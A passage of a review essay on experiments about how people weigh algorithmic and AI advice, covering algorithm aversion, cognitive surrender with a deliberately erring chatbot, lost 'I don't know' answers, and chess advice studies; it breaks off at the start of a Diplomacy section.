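In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to use details from MBA students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. In a practice round, some participants saw how the model's forecasts compared with the true results, some made their own forecasts and saw how those compared, some did both, and some did neither. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

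In the first experiment, about 65% of the participants who had not seen the model perform chose it. Only about 25% of those who had seen it chose it, although its forecasts were better on average. Seeing the model make mistakes made people less likely to choose it, even when their own mistakes had been larger.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw a second estimate and then revised their guess. Everyone saw the same second estimate, but half were told it was the average guess of people in an earlier study, and half that an algorithm had computed it from those people's guesses. The mean weight of advice was 0.30 when the estimate was attributed to people and 0.45 when it was attributed to the algorithm. Participants also favored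 the algorithm when they forecast the chart positions of songs and predicted romantic attraction.

The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Most of Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model make a mistake preferred it too. Both results are therefore compatible with people favouring an algorithm at first and turning against it once they see its errors.

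Logg's participants also compared the algorithm with strangers, while most of Dietvorst's compared it with themselves. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. This difference can't fully explain the results, because Dietvorst's team also found aversion when the alternative was another participant's forecasts. It may also matter that Dietvorst's participants had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, whereas Logg's could move their estimates part of the way toward the algorithm's. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to choose an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

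Experts tend to rely less on machine advice. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to US national security professionals and to laypeople. The professionals gave less weight to the algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate. Chess players who reject an engine's better move may be making the same mistake.

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and that presenting a task as more objective makes people more willing to use an algorithm for it. Logg's result on romantic attraction shows that this tendency has exceptions.

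It is uncertain how long people hold visible errors against a machine. Most of the evidence comes from single decisions, as *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* points out, but people now consult the same systems repeatedly. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, 401 people made financial predictions over 18 days and tended to use an algorithm's advice less when it was inaccurate. This can be sensible learning, and is aversion only if people penalize a machine more than they would a human with the same record, or abandon one that is still better than they are. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller followed people through successive forecasts after a good adviser had given bad advice. Their results did not confirm algorithm aversion, but with only 87 participants, the experiment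 could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The algorithms in the 2015 and 2019 papers were also simple by today's standards. They produced a number but could not give reasons for it or answer questions about it. A chatbot gives reasons, so people might discount its advice less if they discount advice partly because they don't know the reasoning behind it.

### Following the AI against one's own assessment

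People sometimes follow AI advice when they should have kept their own view. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) report an experiment in which participants interacted for real money under uncertainty. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted both the information they had and their own assessment. This often lost them money and also had undesired effects on third parties.

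The experiment was a form of trust game. In the usual version, one player can give money to another, the experimenter multiplies the amount, and the second player decides how much to give back. If an adviser wrongly warns that the second player will keep everything and the first player obeys, both lose a profitable exchange, though the second player never saw the advice and could not dispute it. The same can happen when an official follows a mistaken risk score. The person who receives the advice has the formal right to decide, but someone else may suffer much of the harm from overreliance.

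It is unclear how general the effect of the AI label is. A 2026 student thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, used a simplified version of the game in which ChatGPT gave the advice in half of the trials and another participant did in the rest. People followed both about equally often, with or without time pressure. Its design and sample were different, so the thesis doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that the label alone won't produce overreliance everywhere.

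Self-confidence may explain why the same person resists advice in one situation and follows it in another. According to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people weigh their confidence in the system against their confidence in themselves. They rely on an AI more when they think it is accurate and know little about the subject, and less when they feel sure of their own knowledge, even if the system is demonstrably reliable. Few people can be very sure what a stranger will do in a trust game, whereas a radiologist or a national security analyst has years of training behind a first answer.

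### Confidence before and after conflicting advice

Self-confidence is a good guide to using advice only if people tend to be more confident when they are right. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School examined this in an experiment with 440 people, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. According to Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, each participant had a short conversation with another player, then decided how much money to give that player and predicted how much the other had given them. They rated their confidence in the prediction, saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, then made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

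The researchers had set the estimate above or below each participant's prediction so that everyone faced disagreement. No AI had analysed the conversation. The estimate contained no new information about the other player, but the participants had no way of knowing that.

Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy well, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. This group used advice roughly as it should, mainly when unsure, though about half of its unsure members did not move towards the advice. Among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, confidence made less difference to how often they moved towards the advice.

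Confidence was lower after the advice than before, and it fell more among people who rejected the advice. The weight of advice does not measure this effect. Someone who predicts $6, sees an AI estimate of $9 and stays at $6 has a weight of advice of zero, but may be much less sure of the $6. The rejected advice could still affect their next decision if it depends on how sure they are, such as whether to ask for a second opinion or how much to stake.

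The experiment had no group that received no advice, so part of the drop in confidence might have come from being asked the same question twice. The larger drop among people who rejected the advice could also be partly a statistical effect. Confident people were less likely to change their answers, at least in the group whose confidence matched their accuracy, and people who give high ratings the first time tend to give somewhat lower ones the second time, whatever happens in between. Lower confidence doesn't mean worse judgement, because people should become less sure when a good adviser disagrees, even if they keep their answer.

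### What people say about AI advice and what they do with it

In three experiments with more than 1,250 people, Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London, tested whether disliking AI makes people resist its advice. If it did, surveys of attitudes could help predict who is at risk of overreliance. *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* published the results, and Antipov (2026) reported them in November in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?").

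Participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a human or an AI, and most preferred a human. They then made investment decisions that could win or lose them real money. For each decision, they chose an amount, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could then change the amount. In all three experiments, people gave the AI's advice about as much weight as the human's. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less than it influenced others.

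*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reports two earlier experiments of this kind, probably part of the same set. Participants stated their preference on a scale from 0 (a strong preference for an AI adviser) through 50 (indifference) to 100 (a strong preference for a human). The 138 people in the first experiment averaged 56.78, which is only a slight preference for humans, so the result supports few conclusions about people firmly opposed to AI. Their mean weight of advice was 0.43, higher than the typical 0.3, but they still moved less than halfway from their own view towards the advice on average. The second experiment, with 578 people, had the same pattern.

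Musso (2024), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, found that people who strongly preferred one kind of adviser relied more on its advice. The claim that attitudes don't affect reliance therefore holds for the average participant, but probably not for people with strong preferences.

A mild preference for human over AI advice can have little effect on behavior because people usually decide whether to take advice without comparing advisers. Suppose someone would rate a human adviser's help at 8 out of 10 and an AI's at 7. Given a choice, they would pick the human every time, and a survey would record a clear preference. But once the AI has given its advice and no human is available, they only have to decide whether help they rate at 7 is worth taking. In Musso's second experiment, people's intention to take advice from a given source predicted their behavior better than their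 preference between the two sources did. The researchers also suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons largely unrelated to the soundness of a particular piece of advice. Kappes sees the same gap between attitudes and behavior outside the laboratory, especially among young people, who use AI more than older people do but view it more negatively.

The experiments did not test whether the AI's advice was good, so they can't show whether participants overrelied or underrelied on it. They show only that a sceptical attitude would have done little to protect participants from bad advice or to stop them benefiting from good advice.

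The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes experiments with a health care scenario and a finance scenario. In both, people moved further towards a human expert's advice than towards an AI's. They gave the AI similar weight in the two scenarios but gave the human expert more in health care. Results may vary between studies partly because "human advice" means different things. Logg compared an algorithm's advice with the guesses of earlier participants, while these experiments compared an AI's advice with that of doctors and financial experts. People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a stranger's but less than a doctor's.

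*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a similar result from a field experiment with customers of a large European savings bank. The bank gave some customers investment advice that an AI had produced alone, and others advice on which a human banker had the final say. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, and the banker's involvement did not make it worse. The result may differ from Musso and Kappes' because the stakes were different, or because the customers had an existing relationship with the bank, which an anonymous adviser in an online experiment can't offer.

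People's stated opinions can also understate their preference for human advice. In a meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people rated AI and human advice about equally in studies where they only judged it, but strongly preferred human advice in studies where they had to decide whether to follow it. A survey in which people rate sample answers could therefore miss a reluctance to follow AI advice that appears only when they have to act.

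People's stated attitudes toward AI probably have the most influence on whether they ask it for advice at all. Musso and Kappes assigned the adviser at random, so participants didn't make that choice, and the results describe people who had already received the advice. In everyday life, someone who distrusts chatbots can avoid using them, but this offers less protection when advice arrives unasked, such as in an AI-written summary at the top of search results.

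## How people take a machine's answer without forming a view

In most experiments on weighing advice, people commit to an answer before they see the adviser's. People who open a chatbot usually haven't committed to one. They choose whether to ask, whether to think about the question before reading the reply, whether to check it, and how sure to feel afterwards. They can skip both the thinking and the checking and still submit the chatbot's answer as their own.

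In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments and a small online replication, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in all.

### A reasoning test with an unreliable chatbot

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each suggest a quick but wrong answer. In one classic item, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake, and the question is how long it takes to cover half the lake. The answer is 47 days, because the patch grows from half the lake to the whole lake on the last day. Many people think of 24, which is half of 48. They can find the mistake in seconds without looking anything up, because a patch that covered half the lake on day 24 would cover all of it on day 25.

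Shaw and Nave put a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. Participants could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it, and typed their own final answers. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

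| First experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Answers followed, when consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct final answers | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong (rounded to 15 in the abstract). People rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, so some of them were checking, but they still followed four out of five of the wrong answers they saw.

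That figure overstates how often the chatbot caused people's mistakes, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't consult it, the whole 14.3-point loss came from the 52.8% of trials on which they did, or about 27 correct answers lost per 100 consultations. People followed the wrong answer in 80 of those 100, so in roughly two thirds of those 80 they would probably have been wrong without the chatbot too. They still overrelied on it, since they could have made the check.

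The chatbot raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it, but they got only about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46%. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. In Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment, by contrast, confidence fell after people saw an AI estimate that conflicted with their own prediction, a conflict that can't arise for someone who hasn't made a prediction.

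People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in the first experiment, but the difference was not reliable in the second.

### Surrender and offloading

Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when a person hands a machine a limited task, such as arithmetic, and keeps control of the problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) gives the calculator as the standard case. Offloading differs from surrender. Suppose the question is how much of the lake the lily pads cover on day 30. Someone who realises that they need to halve the area 18 times, and asks a chatbot for 2 to the power of 18, has offloaded the arithmetic, while someone who pastes in the question and copies the reply has surrendered. Both may submit the same correct answer, one part in 262,144.

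Shaw and Nave classified only the trials on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, because surrender and offloading can otherwise lead to the same final answer. They counted following the wrong answer as surrender (73.2% of these trials) and overriding it with the right answer as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people overrode the chatbot but were still wrong.

These labels describe participants' answers but are meant to distinguish how they thought. A participant who reasoned carefully to 24 and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered. One who dismissed the chatbot's reply and solved the puzzle alone would count as having offloaded, though they had delegated nothing. The 73.2% is best read as an upper limit on how often people surrendered in these trials.

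People's own accounts show the process more directly but less precisely. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating the information and code an AI gave them. When they got stuck, some asked the AI for more help instead of repairing their own understanding. They felt ashamed of relying on it and frustrated when it was confidently wrong. The researchers think these feelings gave the students less reason to stop, but such accounts can't establish cause.

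### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot on all but one question, and about half had a 30-second limit per question. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

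There is only weak evidence that time pressure makes people defer more. People with a time limit consulted the chatbot slightly less often than those without one (49.9% of trials against 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis finds more surrender relative to offloading under time pressure, but most of the change came from people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and then failed to find the right one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists' use of AI, describes earlier research on automation bias as also inconclusive about time pressure.

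In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. These participants also learned after every question whether they had been right.

| Third experiment | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right chatbot answers followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong chatbot answers overridden | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
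| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback together made people more selective. They overrode twice as many wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. But their unaided accuracy rose even more, so wrong answers from the chatbot now lowered their accuracy by about 19 points compared with working alone, up from 12. Wrong answers did more harm to people who were willing and able to solve the puzzles themselves. Since the same group received both pay and feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

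### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would have preferred to give no answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on that choice, with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always made something up.

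In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. The shares were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments varied whether pay depended on accuracy. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question.

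| Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Repeat with reminders, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Repeat with reminders, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice displayed, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
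| Advice displayed, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When the AI's advice was displayed and there were no stakes, people answered about 92% of the questions wrongly, compared with 38% when they had no AI. Some of the extra errors replaced "I don't know", but others replaced correct answers, whose share fell from 27% to 7%. One or two of the 18 stored AI answers matched answers the researchers accepted, so someone who copied everything would have got between 6% and 11% right. The participants' 7% is what near-total copying would produce.

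The advice had about the same effect whether people asked for it or saw it without asking. An AI answer that appears on the screen may therefore affect even a person who would never consult a chatbot. Unlike search engine users, though, the participants couldn't look elsewhere for an answer without leaving the task.

People relied on the AI less when money was at stake, but they still asked for its advice on most questions. They asked on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other. They also got more answers right. The researchers had predicted that stakes would make people decline to answer more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. Stakes did make people decline somewhat more often in the later experiments, but AI did not measurably weaken the effect.

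Under the payment rule, a participant who left all six questions blank would have lost nothing. By the same rule, participants who were shown AI advice lost an average of about 39 cents, compared with 4 cents for those without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that when a fluent answer is available, people set a lower threshold for how much they need to know before answering. Their confidence data allow a simpler explanation. When the reward and the penalty are equal, answering pays if the chance of being right is above one half. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants with stakes but no AI averaged only 38 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those with AI averaged 74. If people took these ratings as probabilities, those with AI were right to answer by their own estimate. Their mistake was to believe the AI, and their threshold for answering need not have changed at all. (Without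 stakes the averages were 30 and 76.)

### Was it reasonable to follow the AI?

Critics of such experiments can object that it is sensible to follow a source that is usually right, and that the researchers made this look foolish by secretly choosing the cases where the source fails. If someone rewired half the calculators in an office overnight, the accountants' wrong totals the next day would not show that they were careless.

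Marcoccia and colleagues reply that their AI was usually wrong, so following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This doesn't answer the objection, because the strategy-graded standard that Fok and Weld defend judges people by how reliable they could expect the AI to be. The participants didn't know which model they were using, and they had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions to make it fail. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading chatbots in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. A participant used to those chatbots had some reason to expect a correct answer.

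Shaw and Nave accept part of the objection, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support it further. In their first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half of the time, yet people with access to it got more answers right overall than people without it (about 51% against 46%). Most people get these puzzles wrong, so someone who wasn't going to think any harder was better off following even an adviser that was right only about half of the time.

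The incentives help test this defence. A bonus doesn't change how reliable an adviser is, so people who follow an adviser only because they think it more accurate than themselves have no reason to follow it less when offered a bonus. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants followed the advice less when offered one and did better as a result, so part of their reliance without a bonus was a way of saving effort. Saving effort may also be reasonable when nothing depends on the answer, as with the colour of a cartoon turtle. But most of the reliance remained even with a bonus, as one would expect if people sincerely believed the answers.

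Feedback is a better test because it shows people how reliable the adviser is. Shaw and Nave's participants still followed 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers when they received pay and feedback. But each participant saw the chatbot on only six questions, and it got about three of them wrong. The 58% also includes answers they gave before they had learned anything from the feedback.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test that separates feedback from pay and gives people more evidence to learn from. Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong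 one with others. The fifth was about a question the student was unsure of, and the AI always disagreed with the student's original answer.

| Students who adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answer after each conversation | 95% | 61% |
| Not told | 90% | 89% |

When students got no feedback, an AI that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. When they got feedback, they adjusted, but not enough. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were unsure of their answers, but 61% switched after watching the AI fail four times in a row. On two-option questions, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the other option is always correct.

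In a third experiment, the researchers assigned feedback at random and ended with a question that each student had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence. With feedback, 67% of students gave up the correct answer when the AI had a good record, and 21% did when it had a bad one. Without feedback, the shares were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Methods for making people think before they see advice rely on people forming a view first, but doing so only partly protected these students. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the AI had instructions to persuade them. Only 17% of students adopted the AI's answer when it was stated without a conversation, compared with 42% after a conversation.

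These results partly support the defence, because people do respond to a machine's record when they can see it. But the defence holds only if people have good grounds for thinking the source reliable, and most students started trusting the AI without seeing a record. In a fourth experiment, 83% of the people who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Outside the laboratory, people often ask about things they can't judge and may never learn whether the answer was right, so a mistaken belief in the AI's reliability can last.

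People often take an AI's success in one area as evidence of broader competence, and may do so more readily when it seems to think like a human, according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026). Such success is weak evidence of accuracy on other subjects, but someone whose chatbot is excellent at summarising films may still trust it on the colour of a football kit. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, writes that AI systems lack the signs of failure that would warn a user to stop deferring to them.

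The defence also doesn't excuse skipping a check that takes seconds. With pay and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants got 64% of the puzzles right without the chatbot, so many of them could work out answers that others copied. On the film questions, participants couldn't work out the colour of a turtle they had never seen. Their fault, if any, was being so confident in an answer they couldn't check.

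### Surrender and automation bias

The older term, automation bias, seems to fit equally well the student in the flight simulator who obeyed a false directive and the person who copies 24 without thinking about lily pads. Shaw and Nave say that automation bias concerns specific errors, while surrender is a broader disposition to depend on the machine's judgement.

Shaw and Nave's measure doesn't capture that difference. It counts people who followed a wrong answer, a mistake that automation bias researchers would call a commission error. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter measure, which counts only cases where wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. Shaw and Nave didn't collect first judgements, so they can't tell these cases from ones where the person had already made the same mistake as the AI.

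They also propose that AI forms a "System 3" of human thought, alongside intuition (System 1) and deliberation (System 2). Shimabukuro (2026), in an essay written with the help of Anthropic's Claude, objects that they haven't shown why AI needs a new system. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s that notebooks and other external aids can be part of a person's thinking. The experiments can't show whether AI is a new system of thought, because the results would look the same if the chatbot were just a persuasive source of information.

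The usual measures of automation bias count correct judgements overturned by bad advice, so they leave out people who had no judgement to overturn. They miss the fall in "I don't know" answers among Marcoccia and colleagues' participants, many of whom went from having no answer to being confident in a false one.

Surrender is also a useful concept when the machine is right. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026), a study of people who manage diabetes with the help of computing systems, similarly distinguishes overreliance from disengagement. Disengaged people interpret, question and verify less on their own initiative, which can happen even if the system is reliable and they make no errors. Someone who copies the correct answer, "47 days", from a chatbot would not show up in a count of errors, even though they would have copied the wrong answer, "24 days", just as readily. Researchers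 would have to examine people's thinking to detect this when the advice is correct, for example by asking them to explain the answer or to solve a slightly altered puzzle without help.

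## What chess and Diplomacy players do with advice during a game

Experiments with estimates and puzzles usually score each decision separately. Copying a wrong answer to the lily pad puzzle doesn't make the next puzzle harder. In a game, each move creates the position from which the player has to find the next one, so advice that improves one decision can make later decisions worse.

### Being told the move and being told to look

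Poulidis, Ge and colleagues looked for this effect in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held official master titles. They described the results in 2025 in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* The players competed in full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments, which the researchers call an action signal. In others, the tool only alerted them that such a moment had come, which the researchers call an attention signal. In the rest, the players had no help.

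| Compared with no help | Action signal | Attention signal |
|---|---|---|
| The signalled move | Much better | Better |
| The moves after it | More mistakes, slower decisions | Stronger play |
| Overall | Better | Better |

Players who were shown the best move played it quickly and then struggled when they had to continue alone. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect. One participant told them, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

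The recommended move was nearly always better than the one the player would have found, so following the signal was not overreliance in the usual sense. The harm appears only on later moves, when players had no advice. The researchers' summary doesn't give the size of this harm, but players still did better overall in games with action signals than in games without help, so it did not cancel the gain.

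An alert with no content helps because a chess player has limited time and rarely knows which positions deserve it. A strong player can overlook a winning combination during a game yet find it quickly in a puzzle book, where they already know a solution exists. An attention signal gives the player that same knowledge during a game.

That would explain why alerts helped experts most. Attention signals gave experts more than 70% of the benefit of action signals. If seeing the best moves raised an expert's average score from 0.50 to 0.60, for example, alerts alone would raise it to more than 0.57. Less experienced players gained less from alerts, presumably because an alert doesn't help much if the player can't find the good move.

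An attention signal influences when the player thinks hard, but the player still chooses the move. Other forms of help fall between this and a recommended move. In hand-and-brain chess, for example, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses the move. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* used this format to study how people share control with an AI.

Players who get used to alerts might also take the lack of one as a sign that nothing important is happening, and make omission errors like those of the students in the flight simulator. The stronger play after an alert doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't show what players do when the tool misses a critical moment.

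### Why play can get worse after a good move

Poulidis and colleagues attribute the uncharted waters effect to reduced effort. A player who works out a move also considers the opponent's likely replies, and so does part of the work for the next move. A player who copies a move has to start the next one from scratch. This fits the finding that players took longer over the following moves, since they should have moved faster if they had simply kept making less effort.

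The recommended move may also lead to positions that are too hard for the player. An engine looks for the move that is best if both sides play well afterwards. Let V* be the average result a player can expect from a position with perfect play, and V^H the result that a particular human can expect when playing on alone. If s_a is the position after move a, the two standards for choosing a move are

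$$a_{\text{engine}} = \arg\max_a V^*(s_a) \qquad\qquad a_{\text{human}} = \arg\max_a V^H(s_a)$$

Suppose a sacrifice wins by force if the player finds each of the next three moves, and loses otherwise. A player with a 70% chance of finding each move would win about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A quiet move that gives the same player a 60% chance of winning is better, although the engine would score it as a mistake.

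Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested whether such differences matter with real players. They trained a neural network on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating move and how their games end, and used it to find the moves with the highest V^H. They recruited 20 players at chess clubs, who played 600 games in total. Each game started just after a move the researchers had chosen, either an ordinary human move, the engine's best move or the move with the highest V^H. The participant then played on without help against a program that imitated a human of similar strength.

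Players rated below 2000 did better after the moves chosen for them than after the engine's moves. Among the weakest players, the gap was more than 35 percentage points. Players rated above 2000 did equally well after either kind of move.

Players in this experiment didn't decide whether to follow advice and couldn't calculate before the first move, whichever kind it was, so differences in effort at the recommended move can't explain the result. The engine's moves themselves led weaker players into positions they couldn't handle.

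However, the researchers had picked positions where they expected a gap of at least 20 points. In their simulations with random positions, the moves chosen for human players beat the engine's by just over two points for players rated 800 and by about 0.3 points for players rated 2400. Most engine recommendations therefore don't lead players into positions they can't handle. Poulidis and colleagues gave their signals at critical moments, where the difference may be larger, so both reduced effort and unfamiliar positions could have contributed to the decline they found.

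Narayanan and colleagues also simulated games in which the machine supplied more than one move. For players rated 800, the human-centred moves were better even when the machine made up to half the moves. For players rated 2400, they were better only up to about one move in twenty. Beyond that, the engine's own choices won more games, because the engine would often play the difficult continuation too.

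A club player who will have an engine's help throughout the game should follow its advice, but one who gets only a single hint has some reason to prefer a simpler move. If moves were scored by the engine's evaluations, rejecting the hint would count as underreliance, even though the player might win more games by rejecting it.

### Tournament players who kept their own evaluations

In these two experiments, players received the advice, or its result, before committing to a move. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked players for their own judgement first. They recruited 102 people at chess tournaments in Lebanon and showed them 20 positions from past games. Participants judged whether each position gave White or Black a large advantage (2.4 pawns) or a slight one (0.7 pawns). After every ten positions, they saw another person's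 answers to the same questions and could change their own. Each participant won $10 if a randomly selected answer was correct, which was a substantial prize given that the tournament fee was about $5.

One adviser was an International Master rated 2335, who got 75% of the positions right. The other was an unrated casual player who got 15% right, fewer than the 25% expected from guessing. Every participant saw one round of answers from each. About half the participants knew which adviser was which, while the others knew only that the answers were equally likely to come from either one.

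When the researchers split the participants into halves by rating, they found that both halves improved by exactly the same amount. They had hoped good advice would help the weaker players catch up, since those players had more to gain.

| Advice from the strong player | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the advice | 32.9% | 41.2% |
| Correct after the advice | 42.5% | 50.8% |
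| Correct if they had copied every answer | 75% | 75% |
| Kept their own answer when they disagreed and knew his rating | 46.8% | 52.5% |
| Switched to his answer in the same cases | 39.2% | 42.5% |

Participants kept their own answers in about half of their disagreements with the adviser. This is underreliance, because those who knew his rating had good reason to expect him to be right more often than they were. He was rated 2335, while the participants with an official rating averaged 1490. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1490 can expect to score less than one point in a hundred games against him.

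The weaker players kept their own answers slightly less often than the stronger players did, but they lost more because more of the answers they kept were wrong. Bouacida and colleagues estimated what each participant would have scored by following the adviser whenever both their records suggested the adviser was more likely to be right. In the rounds with good advice, the weaker half missed out on a further 30 percentage points and the stronger half on 22.

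Some participants made a different mistake. In 12.3% of their disagreements with the adviser known to be strong, the weaker players moved closer to his answer without adopting it. If a player thinks Black has a large advantage and a master thinks White does, "a slight advantage for White" may feel like a reasonable compromise. Compromising with an adviser often improves numerical estimates, but here only an exact match counted, so a compromise was always wrong when the master was right.

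The evidence is weaker for participants who did not know which adviser they had. If they had copied every answer, they would have been right 45% of the time on average, because they would have followed the casual player too. That is about 14 points better than the weaker half did alone but only about 3 points better than the stronger half. The estimates of 30 and 22 points leave out the rounds with bad advice, so they overstate what these participants could have gained by trusting an unknown adviser. Among participants who knew the adviser's strength, the estimates were 28 and 21 points, and the difference between the halves could be due to chance. Both halves clearly underrelied on the master, but it is less certain how much more the weaker half lost by doing so.

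Participants also sometimes overrelied on advice. Even when they knew that the answers came from the casual player, the weaker half switched to his answer in 14.0% of disagreements and the stronger half in 9.5%.

Bouacida and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, may have anchored on answers they had spent time on, or may have wanted to stay in control. Their questionnaire did not support the last explanation, since people who expressed a stronger desire for control were no more likely to keep their answers. Overconfidence about general playing strength is also an unlikely explanation, because ratings make it unusually hard for chess players to deceive themselves about who is better. But a player may accept that a master is stronger and still feel sure about a particular position.

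These findings all concern human advisers. The researchers avoided eng advisers because chess players regard engine analysis as the gold standard. They also used engine evaluations as the correct answers, so an engine adviser would in effect have given players the answers. Players might well have copied them, as players in Poulidis and colleagues' experiment copied action signals. But the two experiments also differ in when the advice arrived and in whether players chose moves or evaluated positions, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in results comes from trust in engines.

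### Advice in a game of negotiation

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for more than half of the points on the map. All players write down their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. Between turns they negotiate, and may lie. How good a move is depends on which private promises the other players will keep, so no engine can score it as neatly as a chess move.

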